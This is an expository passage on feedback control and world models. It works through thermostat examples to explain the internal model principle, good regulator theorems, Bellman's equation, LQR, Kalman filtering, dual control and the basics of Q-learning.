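When the error reaches zero, the controller has no signal to act on, so its next output depends on its own dynamics. A constant disturbance obeys $dD/dt = 0$. At zero error, the integrator's rule $dO/dt = k(R - P)$ becomes $dO/dt = 0$, which is the same equation. The integrator can therefore hold a constant nonzero output without an error signal, which a proportional controller can't. A disturbance that drifts at a steady rate obeys $d^2D/dt^2 = 0$, and cancelling it takes two integrators in series, one of which comes to hold the rate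 of drift.

Now suppose that the outdoor temperature pushes the room up and down by 5 degrees every day. A sine wave of this kind obeys

$$\frac{d^2D}{dt^2} = -\omega^2 D$$

with $\omega = 2\pi/24$ per hour. An integral controller with a gain of 1 per hour leaves an error that swings by about 1.3 degrees either way for ever. The principle suggests giving the controller an oscillator with the same period, driven by the error $e$:

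$$\frac{d^2O}{dt^2} = -\omega^2 O + a\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

If we measure temperatures from the reference, the error is $e = -(O + D)$. Substituting this in, the terms in $D$ cancel because $D$ obeys the exosystem's equation, and what remains is

$$\frac{d^2e}{dt^2} + a\,\frac{de}{dt} + \omega^2 e = 0$$

For any positive $a$, this error dies away. With $a = 0.5$ per hour and the oscillator starting at rest as the swing begins, the error peaks at about 1.9 degrees after four hours and falls to 0.04 degrees after a day. By then the oscillator is swinging almost exactly opposite to the weather. The designer supplied only its period, and the errors set its amplitude and timing. If the designer sets the period to 23 hours by mistake, an error of about 0.23 degrees either way remains. An inexact copy still helps, but perfect cancellation requires the exact period. A room that faces both constant cold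 and a daily swing needs an integrator as well as an oscillator.

The argument depends on the demand for robustness. A controller without an integrator could measure the weather directly and compute the heat required. If the weather alone would bring the room to 5°C and the target is 20°C, it calls for 15 degrees of heating, and the error is zero. But if the heater has lost a tenth of its power, the room stops at 18.5°C and stays there, whereas an integral controller would still bring it to 20°C.

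This is hard to reconcile with Conant and Ashby's view of feedback. They called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" to regulation that senses the cause of a disturbance. In their example, a cow in a stream of icy air detects the cold through its skin and produces more heat before its blood cools, whereas a mechanism that responds to blood temperature can act only after the blood has cooled. They argued that a regulator that gets information about a disturbance only through the outcome cannot eliminate all variation in that outcome.

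The two claims are compatible because Conant and Ashby count every outcome, including those just after the disturbance changes, while Francis and Wonham consider only the error that remains in the long run. Calling error-driven control "inferior" is still too strong, because sensing the cause gives perfect results only if the regulator has an accurate figure for the effect of each action, which Conant and Ashby assume. The cow has both mechanisms, and Conant and Ashby describe the error-driven one as a reserve.

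The original principle applies when the plant and the exosystem are both linear and the plant has a finite number of variables and constant parameters. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, adds that it must be possible to stabilise the plant and to infer what matters about its state from the measurements. Control theorists have extended the principle to nonlinear plants, but under further conditions and often only near a particular operating point.

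On this definition, the integrator is a model of the disturbance, and the 15 degrees it has accumulated are the model's current state. This is about the simplest model possible, since it copies a system in which nothing changes. It also leaves out the plant. The controller by definition has no effect on the exosystem, so a model of the exosystem contains no information about the effects of the controller's actions. The designer still has to supply that knowledge by giving $k$ the right sign.

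### Ascribing beliefs to a controller

Cognitive scientists often describe the brain's internal models as probabilities that it updates in response to evidence, which looks quite unlike an integrator. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) connect the two. They start from a version of the principle by Hepburn and Wonham that doesn't assume linearity, and define a model as a dynamics-preserving map from the states of one system onto those of a simpler one.

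Suppose a disturbance runs through four stages, pushing up, down, up and down, and a controller alternates between two states, pushing down and pushing up. We can map stages one and three to the controller's "down" state and stages two and four to its "up" state. We then reach the same controller state whether we advance the disturbance one stage and apply the map, or apply the map and advance the controller one step. In this sense the controller is a model of the disturbance, although it can't distinguish stage one from stage three.

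Baltieri and colleagues then read the map backwards. When the controller is in its "down" state, the disturbance must be in stage one or three, and an observer can treat this set as the controller's belief. At the next step the belief becomes "two or four", as someone reasoning correctly would conclude. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, but they fit a general form of Bayesian filtering, which tracks a hidden, changing state by updating beliefs about it. This is a degenerate case because the updates ignore all observations.

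The reason is that the proof assumes the controller runs without using its input once the system has reached its target. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that many controllers violate this assumption, for example any that must react to noise to stay within a margin of error. The assumption also excludes the most interesting part of the process, which is the adjustment itself. An integrator adjusts to new weather only while there is an error, and the theorem describes it only once the error is gone. To show that the controller models the environment alone, the proof must also assume that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify. Without that assumption, they can show only that the controller models the full system, including itself.

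*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops these assumptions. Artificial life researchers have built many agents that manage their tasks with no apparent model, and Brooks's robots seem to be further examples. Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers such cases too.

An on/off thermostat illustrates the construction. Suppose the room's temperature is a whole number of degrees and rises by one each step when the heater is on and falls by one when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 21°C or above, turns it on at 19°C or below, and otherwise leaves it alone. The system then cycles through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer decides that anything from 18 to 22°C is good. All four combinations are therefore good, and the system never leaves them once it enters one. Virgo and colleagues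 call such a set a *regulating set*, and an agent is a good regulator if at least one exists.

The observer can now assign beliefs to the thermostat's states. In this set, the heater is on only at 19 or 20°C, so the "on" state counts as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20. The "off" state counts as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. Suppose the heater is on and the sensor then reads 21. Someone who believed "19 or 20" and knew that the heater adds a degree would conclude that the room is now at 21. The thermostat switches to "off", which counts as the belief "20 or 21". This belief is less precise than the evidence supports but consistent with it, and the definition allows an agent to forget information.

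The proof that this always works is short. The system never leaves the regulating set, so the environment's next state is always among those that the agent's next state stands for. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having beliefs that it updates consistently and that imply its goal is being met.

The beliefs depend partly on the observer. The largest regulating set for this thermostat also includes the temperatures from which it can still recover. An observer who chooses that set will take "on" to mean "between 18 and 21". Virgo and colleagues also point out that their definitions are nearly symmetrical between agent and environment, so the observer decides that the thermostat regulates the room rather than the reverse.

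The model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, yet the theorem still applies to it. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs narrow as clues come in. They cannot yet measure how far a given system is from the doorstop, which limits the result. Since every good regulator has a model in this sense, we learn nothing from finding one in a particular machine beyond the fact that it regulates. The proof also covers only deterministic systems that move in discrete steps.

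### Models as shared information

Ruffini's theorem replaces both maps and beliefs with shared information. Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. If we treat the world $W$ and the regulator $R$ as programs too, the information they share is

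$$M(W{:}R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R)$$

Ruffini says that the regulator contains a model of the world if describing the two together takes fewer bits than describing them separately, apart from small correction terms.

A good regulator, on this approach, makes the world's output simpler. Let $\Delta$ be the number of bits by which the shortest description of the output shrinks when someone switches the regulator on. Ruffini starts from a prior that halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its program. For any particular pair of world and regulator that would explain the observed output $x$, he derives

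$$P(W,R \mid x) \le C \cdot 2^{\,M(W:R) - \Delta}$$

where $C$ is a constant. He concludes that a large $\Delta$ makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world.

The inequality holds, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A radio with a mute button gives a counterexample. The radio plays a fixed recording of a million random bits unless something holds the button down, and the regulator always holds it down, like the constant action in the OR table. Switching this regulator on shortens the description of the output by about a million bits. Yet the regulator's program is only a few bits long, and it can't share more information with the radio than it contains. The inequality is true of this pair only because any particular recording of a million bits was extremely improbable. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ such recordings, so a tiny bound on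 the probability of each one puts no useful limit on their total probability.

Since no algorithm can compute $K$ in general, Ruffini also proposes a practical test, which is to record the output with the regulator on and off, compress both recordings with a standard program such as gzip, and compare the compressed lengths. The test is a reasonable measure of how much a controller regularises its surroundings, but it is weak evidence about what the controller contains.

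### Different verdicts on one thermostat

These results use the word "model" for quite different things, and they classify the same on/off thermostat differently.

| Result | What counts as a model | Does the on/off thermostat have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The action is a function of the system's state | Not by this definition: at 20°C the heater may be on or off |
| Wentworth | The stored summary is equivalent to the posterior | The theorem doesn't apply, because there is only one task |
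| Francis and Wonham | The loop contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics | No, and the temperature never stops cycling |
| Baltieri and colleagues | A map onto the controller's states preserves the dynamics | The theorem doesn't apply, because the thermostat always needs its sensor |
| Virgo and colleagues | An observer can ascribe beliefs that update consistently | Yes |
| Ruffini | The controller and the world share information | Yes, according to Ruffini, in a very compressed form |

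Most of these differences are about words. The thermostat has no integrator, but its two states roughly track the temperature, so Francis and Wonham's "no" and Virgo and colleagues' "yes" are both right. A more substantial disagreement is whether a model belongs to the controller. Anyone can open up a controller and look for an oscillator with a 24-hour period, and the result doesn't depend on what the controller is for. The beliefs that Virgo and colleagues describe depend on real patterns in the thermostat's behavior, but also on an observer's choice of goal and regulating set. A claim that some machine "must have a world model" is much stronger if it means that the model, like the oscillator, can be found by inspecting the machine.

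The sources also disagree about what a designer should do. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem assured designers that building a model would not be a waste of time. Virgo and colleagues reject that inference because the theorem also covers a doorstop, which requires no model-building. They are probably right about regulation toward a single fixed goal. An integrator, for example, can hold a room at 20°C against steady cold without a detailed model of the house. Conant and Ashby's advice makes more sense for a machine that must gather information now for tasks it will meet later, the case Wentworth's conditions describe.

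## How does a controller choose actions when it knows how the world responds?

A complete *world model* gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the action, but a controller also needs a way to choose actions. The best action now depends on what the controller will do later, which depends on the state the present action leads to. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed a method for handling this dependence in the early 1950s, and most methods for acting on a known model still start from his equation. We assume here that the model is known, since estimating it from data is a separate problem.

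### Working backwards from the last step

In the earlier example of a room with a burner, a warm hour earns 1 and an hour of fuel costs 0.5. The burner raises the chance of a warm room next hour from 0 to 0.8 if the room is cold now, and from 0.6 to 0.95 if it is warm. A plan for the day consists of a rule for each hour, which sets whether to run the burner if the room is cold and whether to run it if the room is warm. There are four possible rules for each hour, so there are about 280 trillion plans for 24 hours.

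Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, blamed this kind of explosion on "a demand for too much information". Nobody needs the whole list of future decisions in order to make the present one. His *principle of optimality* states that, whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it leads to. If $V_n(s)$ is the highest total reward a controller can expect from state $s$ with $n$ steps left, then

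$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state that any available action gives. When no steps are left, every value is zero, so the calculation starts at the end and works backwards.

With one hour left, burning fuel can only lose money, so the burner stays off, and a cold room is worth 0 and a warm one 1. With two hours left, lighting the burner in a cold room gives $-0.5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.3$, which beats the 0 from leaving it off. In a warm room, "off" gives 1.6 and "on" gives 1.45. As the horizon grows, the advantage of a warm room over a cold one settles at 1.25. Lighting the burner in a cold room then adds $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$, twice the price of the fuel. In a warm room it adds only $0.35 \times 1.25$, or about 0.44, which is less than the fuel costs.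 The thermostat's policy of heating only a cold room is therefore the best one for these rewards. If fuel cost 0.4 an hour, it would be better to leave the burner on all the time. Each hour takes four sums, so the whole day takes 96.

One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines and a single digging machine, which may break beyond repair on any dig. Suppose a dig in the first mine yields 10 kg and succeeds nine times in ten, while a dig in the second yields 20 kg but succeeds only half the time (these numbers are invented). The second mine has the higher expected yield, 10 kg against 9. But one dig in each mine yields an expected 18 kg if the safer mine comes first and only 14.5 kg if the riskier one does, because a breakdown on the first dig also loses the other mine's gold.

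### The linear quadratic regulator

A table of values works for a room with two states. But a real temperature can take any value, and describing a walking robot's posture takes dozens of numbers, so the table soon becomes impossibly large. The *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR, replaces the table with a formula in one important case, when the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both.

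Let $x$ be the room's deviation from its reference and $u$ the change that the controller makes in an hour, so that the next deviation is $x + u$. Each hour costs $x^2 + u^2$, and the controller has to minimise the total over an unlimited future. Suppose that the total cost from $x$ onwards is $px^2$ for some number $p$. Bellman's equation, with costs instead of rewards, becomes

$$px^2 = \min_u \big[\, x^2 + u^2 + p(x+u)^2 \,\big]$$

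Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = -\frac{p}{1+p}\,x$. If we put this back into the equation, $x^2$ cancels and leaves

$$p = 1 + \frac{p}{1+p}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p^2 = p + 1$$

This is the *Riccati equation* for the room. Its positive solution is $p \approx 1.618$, so the feedback gain $p/(1+p)$ is about 0.618 and each step leaves 0.382 of the error. A room that starts 10 degrees off is 3.8 degrees off after an hour, then 1.5, then 0.6. The total cost is about 162, compared with 200 for removing the whole error in the first hour and 167 for halving it every hour.

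The result is a proportional controller, but nobody had to choose its gain by hand. The same calculation gives a gain of about 0.095 if the cost is $x^2 + 100u^2$, which penalizes control heavily, and 0.99 if the cost is $x^2 + 0.01u^2$. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, points out that engineers usually have to accept the dynamics but can choose the cost function, so they may as well choose one that is easy to solve. "Optimal" is therefore a weaker claim than it may seem, because the designer might adjust the cost until the behaviour looks right.

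Random disturbances that average zero don't change the gain. They add a constant to the cost that no choice of action affects. But if a steady draught cools the room by one degree an hour, this regulator leaves the room about 1.6 degrees too cold permanently, because the model $x + u$ doesn't include the draught. To remove this error, the designer would have to make the draught part of the state, which is again the internal model of Francis and Wonham.

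### Estimating the state

The regulator acts on $x$, but a real sensor gives only a noisy reading of it. The *Kalman filter* combines the readings with the model to estimate the state. Suppose a random disturbance with variance 1 changes the temperature each hour, and the thermometer's error also has variance 1. The filter first predicts the new temperature from its last estimate and the controller's action. It then moves the prediction partway towards the reading.

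How far it should move depends on how uncertain the prediction is. If the prediction's error has variance $P$, the best fraction is $P/(P+1)$. The variance that remains after the correction is also $P/(P+1)$, and the next hour's disturbance adds 1 to it. Once the filter has settled down,

$$P = \frac{P}{P+1} + 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P^2 = P + 1$$

This is the regulator's equation again, so the filter's gain is also 0.618. If the filter predicts 18°C and the thermometer reads 20°C, the new estimate is 19.24°C.

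Kalman and Bucy (1961) called this link between filtering and control the Duality Principle. A large penalty on action in the control problem corresponds to a noisy sensor in the filtering problem. If the thermometer's error has a variance of 100, the filter's gain drops to 0.095, just as the regulator's gain did when the penalty on control was 100 times as large. The regulator's equation runs backwards from future penalties, while the filter's runs forwards from past readings. The two gains are equal here only because both problems use the same numbers, but the equations have the same form for linear systems in general.

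We join the two parts by having the controller treat the filter's estimate $\hat{x}$ as the true state and set $u = -0.618\,\hat{x}$. If the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, no other way of using the same readings gives a lower average cost. This result, the *separation principle*, lets engineers design the filter without considering the goal and the regulator without considering the noise. In the example, the average hourly cost is 1.618 with a perfect sensor and 2.236 with the noisy one.

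Separation works because the controller's action is known, so the filter can account for it exactly and the estimation error is the same whatever the controller does. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) shows that this is harder to prove than it looks. In continuous time, the action affects the readings and the readings determine the action, so a proof must rule out the possibility that a nonlinear controller could extract more information from the data than a linear one. Many early treatments assumed that the error did not depend on the control. The problem disappears if there is any delay between a reading and the action based on it, as there is in the usual discrete-time version.

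### When acting on the best estimate fails

Suppose a robot is in a dark room, and its charger is equally likely to be one metre to its left or one metre to its right. The charger's average position is where the robot already is, so a controller that acts on the average stays still, and the expected squared distance to the charger remains 1. Turning on a lamp would carry a penalty of 0.1 and show the robot where to go, and moving there would carry no penalty. But a controller that treats its estimate as true never turns on the lamp, because if the estimate were true, the lamp would add a penalty without any benefit.

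The separation principle fails here because one of the actions changes how much the robot learns. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) describes a more serious failure for a class of *bilinear* systems, in which actions and states multiply each other. In these systems, the standard controller can be at a local maximum of the cost, so any small change to its action would lower the cost. Linearising the system again around the current estimate doesn't help, because the procedure returns to the same controller after one step.

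Separation still holds in a broader sense if the controller acts on the whole probability distribution over states instead of a single estimate. According to *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), quite general models allow this, and the main condition concerns which data the controller has when it must decide. A robot that represents its situation as "left or right, equally likely" can work out that the lamp reduces its expected cost from 1 to 0.1. However, it must then plan over probability distributions, which far outnumber states. Recht says control becomes "exponentially more difficult" when the state is partly hidden instead of fully visible.

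### Planning again at every step

Most real problems have neither a small table of states nor linear dynamics. *Model predictive control* gives up on finding a rule for every state in advance, and plans only from the state the system is in now:

1. Starting from the latest observation, simulate many candidate sequences of actions over a short horizon.
2. Add up the predicted cost of each sequence and select the cheapest.
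3. Carry out only the first action of that sequence.
4. Observe the result and start again.

Suppose a room is 10 degrees too cold and its heater can add 0, 3 or 6 degrees an hour. Without heating, the temperature stays constant. The controller can choose among 27 heating sequences over three hours. If it scores each hour by adding the square of the heating to the square of the remaining error, the sequence with the lowest total is 6, 3, 0, which should leave the room one degree too cold. But the heater has aged and delivers only 80% of the heat the model predicts.

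| | Start | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the first plan (6, 3, 0) | 10 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Planning again each hour (6, 3, 3) | 10 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

The numbers in the table are degrees below the target. The replanning controller does better than the fixed plan because each new plan starts from the measured temperature, so the model's errors can build up only between observations rather than until the end. The controller never corrects its model for the weak heater, so the model is as wrong in the third hour as in the first.

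This tolerance has limits, which we can calculate for the earlier regulator. If the heater's real effect is $b$ times what the model assumes, each step multiplies the error by $1 - 0.618b$. The error shrinks toward zero for any $b$ between 0 and about 3.2, so the model can be badly wrong about the heater's strength. If $b$ is negative, replanning makes the error grow, as feedback did with the air conditioner. Replanning also doesn't help if one bad action does damage that later actions can't undo.

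Testing every sequence is practical only for small problems. Ten options over twenty steps give $10^{20}$ sequences, so planners in practice sample some of them or use an optimisation method. The horizon also has to be short, which can make the controller neglect what comes after it. The usual remedy is to add an estimate of Bellman's value function at the end of the simulation. Recht explains that a longer simulation reduces the need for an accurate value function but increases the need for an accurate model. In one project he reports, a controller for a radio-controlled car improved its estimate of the final cost with every lap, and after a few laps it drove better than a human operator.

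Engineers also like the method because they can write limits into the planning problem, as with the heater that can't add more than 6 degrees. Recht cites work from 2012 in which a replanning controller kept a simulated humanoid upright even with a poorly specified model. The method is still standard for humanoid robots, and Lee's lecture notes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) include a section on using it to make them walk.

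### Inferring actions from success

The duality between filtering and control suggests that choosing an action might be a kind of inference. We can assume that the agent succeeded and infer which actions it probably took, instead of searching for actions that lead to success. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives a unified account of this approach and traces it to Emanuel Todorov's work on Kalman's duality and several other lines of research.

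Levine adds a yes-or-no variable $O_t$ to each step, which stands for the step being "optimal", and defines its probability as

$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp\big(r(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

For this to be a probability, rewards must be zero or negative, which a designer can ensure by subtracting a constant from them. Given that every step was optimal, the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. This works well when each action has only one possible result. The most probable trajectory is then the one with the highest reward, and Bellman's equation reappears with a softened maximum.

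Inferring actions from success goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain reward of −1 and a gamble that pays 0 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth −5 on average, so the agent should decline it. But if a reward $r$ counts as success with probability $e^r$, the probability of success is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ for the safe option and $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times e^{-10} \approx 0.50$ for the gamble. If both options are equally likely beforehand, success implies a 58% probability that the agent gambled. Changing the −10 to −1,000 makes almost no difference. Multiplying all the rewards by ten, which ought to make the agent more careful, raises the probability of gambling to 99.99%.

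This happens because success is evidence about luck as well as about the action. If the agent gambled and succeeded, the gamble almost certainly yielded 0, just as a rich gambler has probably been lucky. That inference about the past is sound, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether to gamble, because the decision doesn't affect the odds. In Levine's terms, the naive method treats the agent as if it could influence the dynamics as well as its own actions, a mistake explained by the distinction between seeing and doing.

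Levine's correction is to hold the dynamics fixed at their true probabilities and infer only the policy. The value of an action changes from

$$r + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')}\big] \qquad \text{to} \qquad r + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where $V(s')$ is the (softened) value of the next state. The gamble's value drops from −0.7 to −5, and the agent now takes it less than 2% of the time. The corrected method maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, so the agent keeps some randomness in its choices. Levine regards this randomness as a natural way to explore. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds "a clear and simple shortcoming" in Levine's framing, and begins instead from Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. An agent of that kind varies its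 actions only while it is still uncertain which world it is in. A bonus for entropy rewards variety whether or not there is anything left to learn.

### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has gone further and proposed that perception and action both serve a single purpose. His theory, *active inference*, describes an agent with a model of how hidden states $s$ produce observations $o$, and a belief $q(s)$ about the present state. Perception and action both reduce a quantity called *free energy*:

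$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big) - \log p(o)$$

The first term measures how far the belief is from the correct posterior, and it is zero when they match. The second term is the *surprise* of the observation, which is high when the model gives the observation a low probability. Perception reduces the first term by changing the belief, and action can reduce the second by changing what the agent observes.

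A heater shows how this produces goal-directed behaviour. Suppose that its model "expects" the room to be at 20°C, and that it gives this expectation and the thermometer equal weight. If the thermometer reads $y$ and the heater's estimate of the temperature is $\mu$, then, apart from constants,

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu-20)^2$$

When the reading is 16°C, perception sets $\mu$ to 18°C, halfway between the reading and the expectation. The heater can reduce $F$ further only by raising the reading. If it changes its output at a rate proportional to the remaining discrepancy, it is the integral controller from earlier, and the room ends up at 20°C.

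*Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) describes the standard design, which the separation principle permits, as a filter followed by a separate regulator. In that design, the filter's estimate is as accurate as the data allow. In the active inference heater, by contrast, the goal is part of the model and biases the estimate towards it. The heater acts because its estimate of the room's temperature is higher than the thermometer reading. For longer plans, active inference uses *expected* free energy, which penalizes plans for both unwanted observations and remaining uncertainty, so an agent that plans this way has a reason to turn on the lamp.

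The best-known objection is the *dark room problem*. An agent that aims only to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in one, but animals don't do this. Friston and his collaborators reply that surprise is relative to the agent's model. An animal's model leads it to expect food, warmth and company, so a long stay in a dark room with no food is very surprising.

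The reply answers the objection, but it depends heavily on what the animal "expects". The heater's expectation of 20°C is what control theory calls a reference. We can turn almost any cost function $c(o)$ into an expectation by making $p(o)$ proportional to $e^{-c(o)}$, much as Levine does with rewards. Free energy can then describe an animal that seeks food or one that starves in the dark, depending on which expectations the theorist chooses. Defenders of the theory generally accept that the principle itself makes no testable prediction, but argue that specific models of the brain built on it do. That seems right, but the evidence then has to come from those models, and calling a goal an expectation does not by itself explain where the goal came from.

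## How does a controller learn when the dynamics are unknown?

A regulator with a gain of 0.618 is best for a room whose next deviation from the reference is $x + u$. For most real systems, engineers don't know such a formula beforehand and have to estimate it from recorded inputs and outputs, which they call *system identification*. Recht describes a classic method in which the engineer feeds the system random inputs, records how the state responds, and chooses the model that fits the records with the least squared error. This is ordinary curve fitting, except that the engineer also chooses the inputs, and some inputs make it impossible to find the right model no matter how much data is recorded.

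### Records of a working controller

Suppose the room follows the rule

$$x_{\text{next}} = ax + bu$$

with $a$ and $b$ unknown. The number $a$ is the share of a deviation that would remain after an hour without control, and $b$ is the effect of one unit of control. If the controller always sets $u = -0.618x$, the rule becomes $x_{\text{next}} = (a - 0.618b)\,x$. The records show that each deviation shrinks to 0.382 of its size, so $a - 0.618b = 0.382$. That is one equation for two unknowns, and very different rooms satisfy it.

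| $a$ | $b$ | What this would mean | Best gain for the cost $x^2 + u^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The room holds its temperature and the heater works as designed | 0.618 |
| 0.691 | 0.5 | The room partly corrects itself and the heater has half the effect | 0.382 |
| 0.382 | 0 | The room corrects itself and the heater is disconnected | 0 |

If the heater is in fact disconnected, the controller's total cost is 38% higher than it needs to be, and the records contain no sign of this. The values $a = -0.236$ and $b = -1$ also fit the records, so we can't determine even the direction of the heater's effect from them. Random weather doesn't help, because it changes $x$ but $u$ changes in exact proportion to $x$.

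The remedy is to vary $u$ for reasons that have nothing to do with $x$. If the controller sets $u = -0.618x + v$, where $v$ is a random probe, then

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.382x + bv$$

and the response to $v$ gives $b$ directly. A probe of one degree raises the next deviation by 1 in the first room, by 0.5 in the second and not at all in the third. Running the controller for a while at a different gain would also work, because it supplies a second equation.

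Probing makes control worse, though. Suppose random disturbances with variance 1 hit the first room every hour. Probes of half a degree up or down raise the average hourly cost from 1.62 to 2.27, and it takes about 400 hours to estimate $b$ with a standard error of 0.1. Probes of a tenth of a degree add only 0.026 an hour but take 10,000 hours to reach the same precision, so the total added cost is about 262 either way.

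*Persistent excitation* is the general condition on the inputs. For this room, it concerns the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} \sum x^2 & \sum xu \\ \sum xu & \sum u^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

with the sums taken over a stretch of recording. When $u$ is a fixed multiple of $x$, the determinant is zero and least squares has no unique solution. The inputs are persistently exciting if, for some fixed length of recording, every stretch of that length keeps both eigenvalues of the matrix above some positive level. "Persistently" matters because an old burst of probing provides no information about a heater that has weakened since.

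Some tasks don't need random inputs. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) predicts an existing controller's costs using only records of that controller at work, which give the combined effect of room and controller. It uses random inputs to design a better controller, because that requires $a$ and $b$ separately. Methods that don't estimate $a$ and $b$ face the same difficulty. The algorithm in *Model-Free Linear Quadratic Control via Reduction to Expert Prediction* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Lazić and Szepesvári, 2018) takes a random action at fixed intervals, and one version evaluates alternative actions using only data from those moments.

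### Acting as if the estimate were true

The simplest way to use an estimated model is to compute the best controller for it as if it were exact. Control engineers call this *certainty equivalence*, and Recht calls it nominal control. If the estimate is close, the controller is usually close to the best one for the real system.

However, a certainty-equivalent controller does not deliberately probe the system, so errors in its model can go uncorrected. Suppose the true values are $a = b = 1$, but the controller starts with the estimates $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$. The best gain for those estimates is 0.5, and the model predicts that the deviation will halve every hour. The same gain also halves the deviation in the real room, so the controller never corrects its estimates. The loss is small in this case. Starting 10 degrees off, the total cost is 167 instead of the optimal 162. But a controller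 that starts with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ never uses the heater, because its model gives the heater no effect. The room then stays 10 degrees off permanently, as the model predicts.

A controller that revises its estimates also changes its gain, which provides some variation early on. The gain stops changing once the estimates settle, which can happen before they are right.

### Dual control

Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960) introduced *dual control*, in which each action both steers the system and probes it so that later actions can steer it better.

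Suppose a room is 10 degrees off its target temperature, and the controller is equally likely to be connected to a heater or an air conditioner. In each of two hours, the deviation changes by $bu$ plus a random disturbance of variance 1, where $u$ is the controller's input and $b$ is either 1 or −1, depending on the device. The goal is to minimize the sum of the squared deviations at the end of each hour. A controller that uses the average value of $b$, which is zero, does nothing, and its expected sum is 203. A controller can instead push in an arbitrary direction in the first hour, see which way the temperature moves, and correct in the second.

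| Size of the first push (degrees) | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 203 |
| 1 | 148 |
| 2.5 | 110 |
| 5 | 127 |

The first push brings the room no closer to its reference on average, and half the time it makes things worse. It is worth making only because the controller uses the result to choose what to do next. If the push is too small, the disturbance hides its effect, while a very large push increases the cost by more than the extra certainty reduces it.

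Taking uncertainty into account is not enough to produce such a push. Suppose a controller knows only that $b$ has mean $\hat b$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that it minimises the expected value of $(x + bu)^2$ for the next step alone. It then chooses

$$u = -\frac{\hat b}{\hat b^2 + \sigma^2}\,x$$

With $\hat b = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the controller corrects only half the error. Engineers call this a *cautious* controller. Caution avoids big mistakes, but it also weakens the controller's actions when it most needs information. *Dual adaptive controllers* (2025), a set of lecture slides from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, describes this conflict as the fundamental paradox of adaptive control, because good control requires small signals and good estimation requires large ones.

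In principle, Bellman's equation resolves the conflict if the state includes the controller's uncertainty as well as the temperature. For the room with unknown $a$ and $b$ and Gaussian uncertainty, the state consists of six numbers: the temperature, two estimates, two variances and a covariance. At the last step, the best action is the cautious one, because information has no further use. At earlier steps, the equation has no analytical solution, and numerical solutions are impractical for all but the smallest problems. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) therefore discusses approximations, many of which add some form of active probing to a cautious controller.

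A rough calculation shows how much probing is worthwhile. If the controller spends a total of $E$ on probing, the squared error left in its estimates is proportional to $1/E$, and so is the hourly loss from using a slightly wrong gain. Over $T$ hours the regret is then about

$$E + \frac{cT}{E}$$

for some constant $c$. This is smallest when $E = \sqrt{cT}$, so regret grows with the square root of time, and a run that is a hundred times longer has only ten times the regret. Tu and Recht report that several model-based algorithms achieve this rate on linear quadratic problems and that it is close to the best possible. A learner can therefore come within a constant factor of the ideal without solving the dual control problem exactly, although that factor may be large.

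### Learning values from experience

A controller can also learn without estimating the dynamics. Watkins's *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action in each state. Let $Q(s,u)$ be the total reward that the controller can expect if it takes action $u$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so that the total stays finite. After each step, the learner has seen a state $s$, an action $u$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and it makes one change:

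$$Q(s,u) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,u) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(s',u')\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, except that it uses the one next state that occurred instead of averaging over all possible next states. The learner can't compute that average because it doesn't know the probabilities. But over many visits the next states occur in proportion to those probabilities, so taking many small steps of size $\eta$ roughly averages over them.

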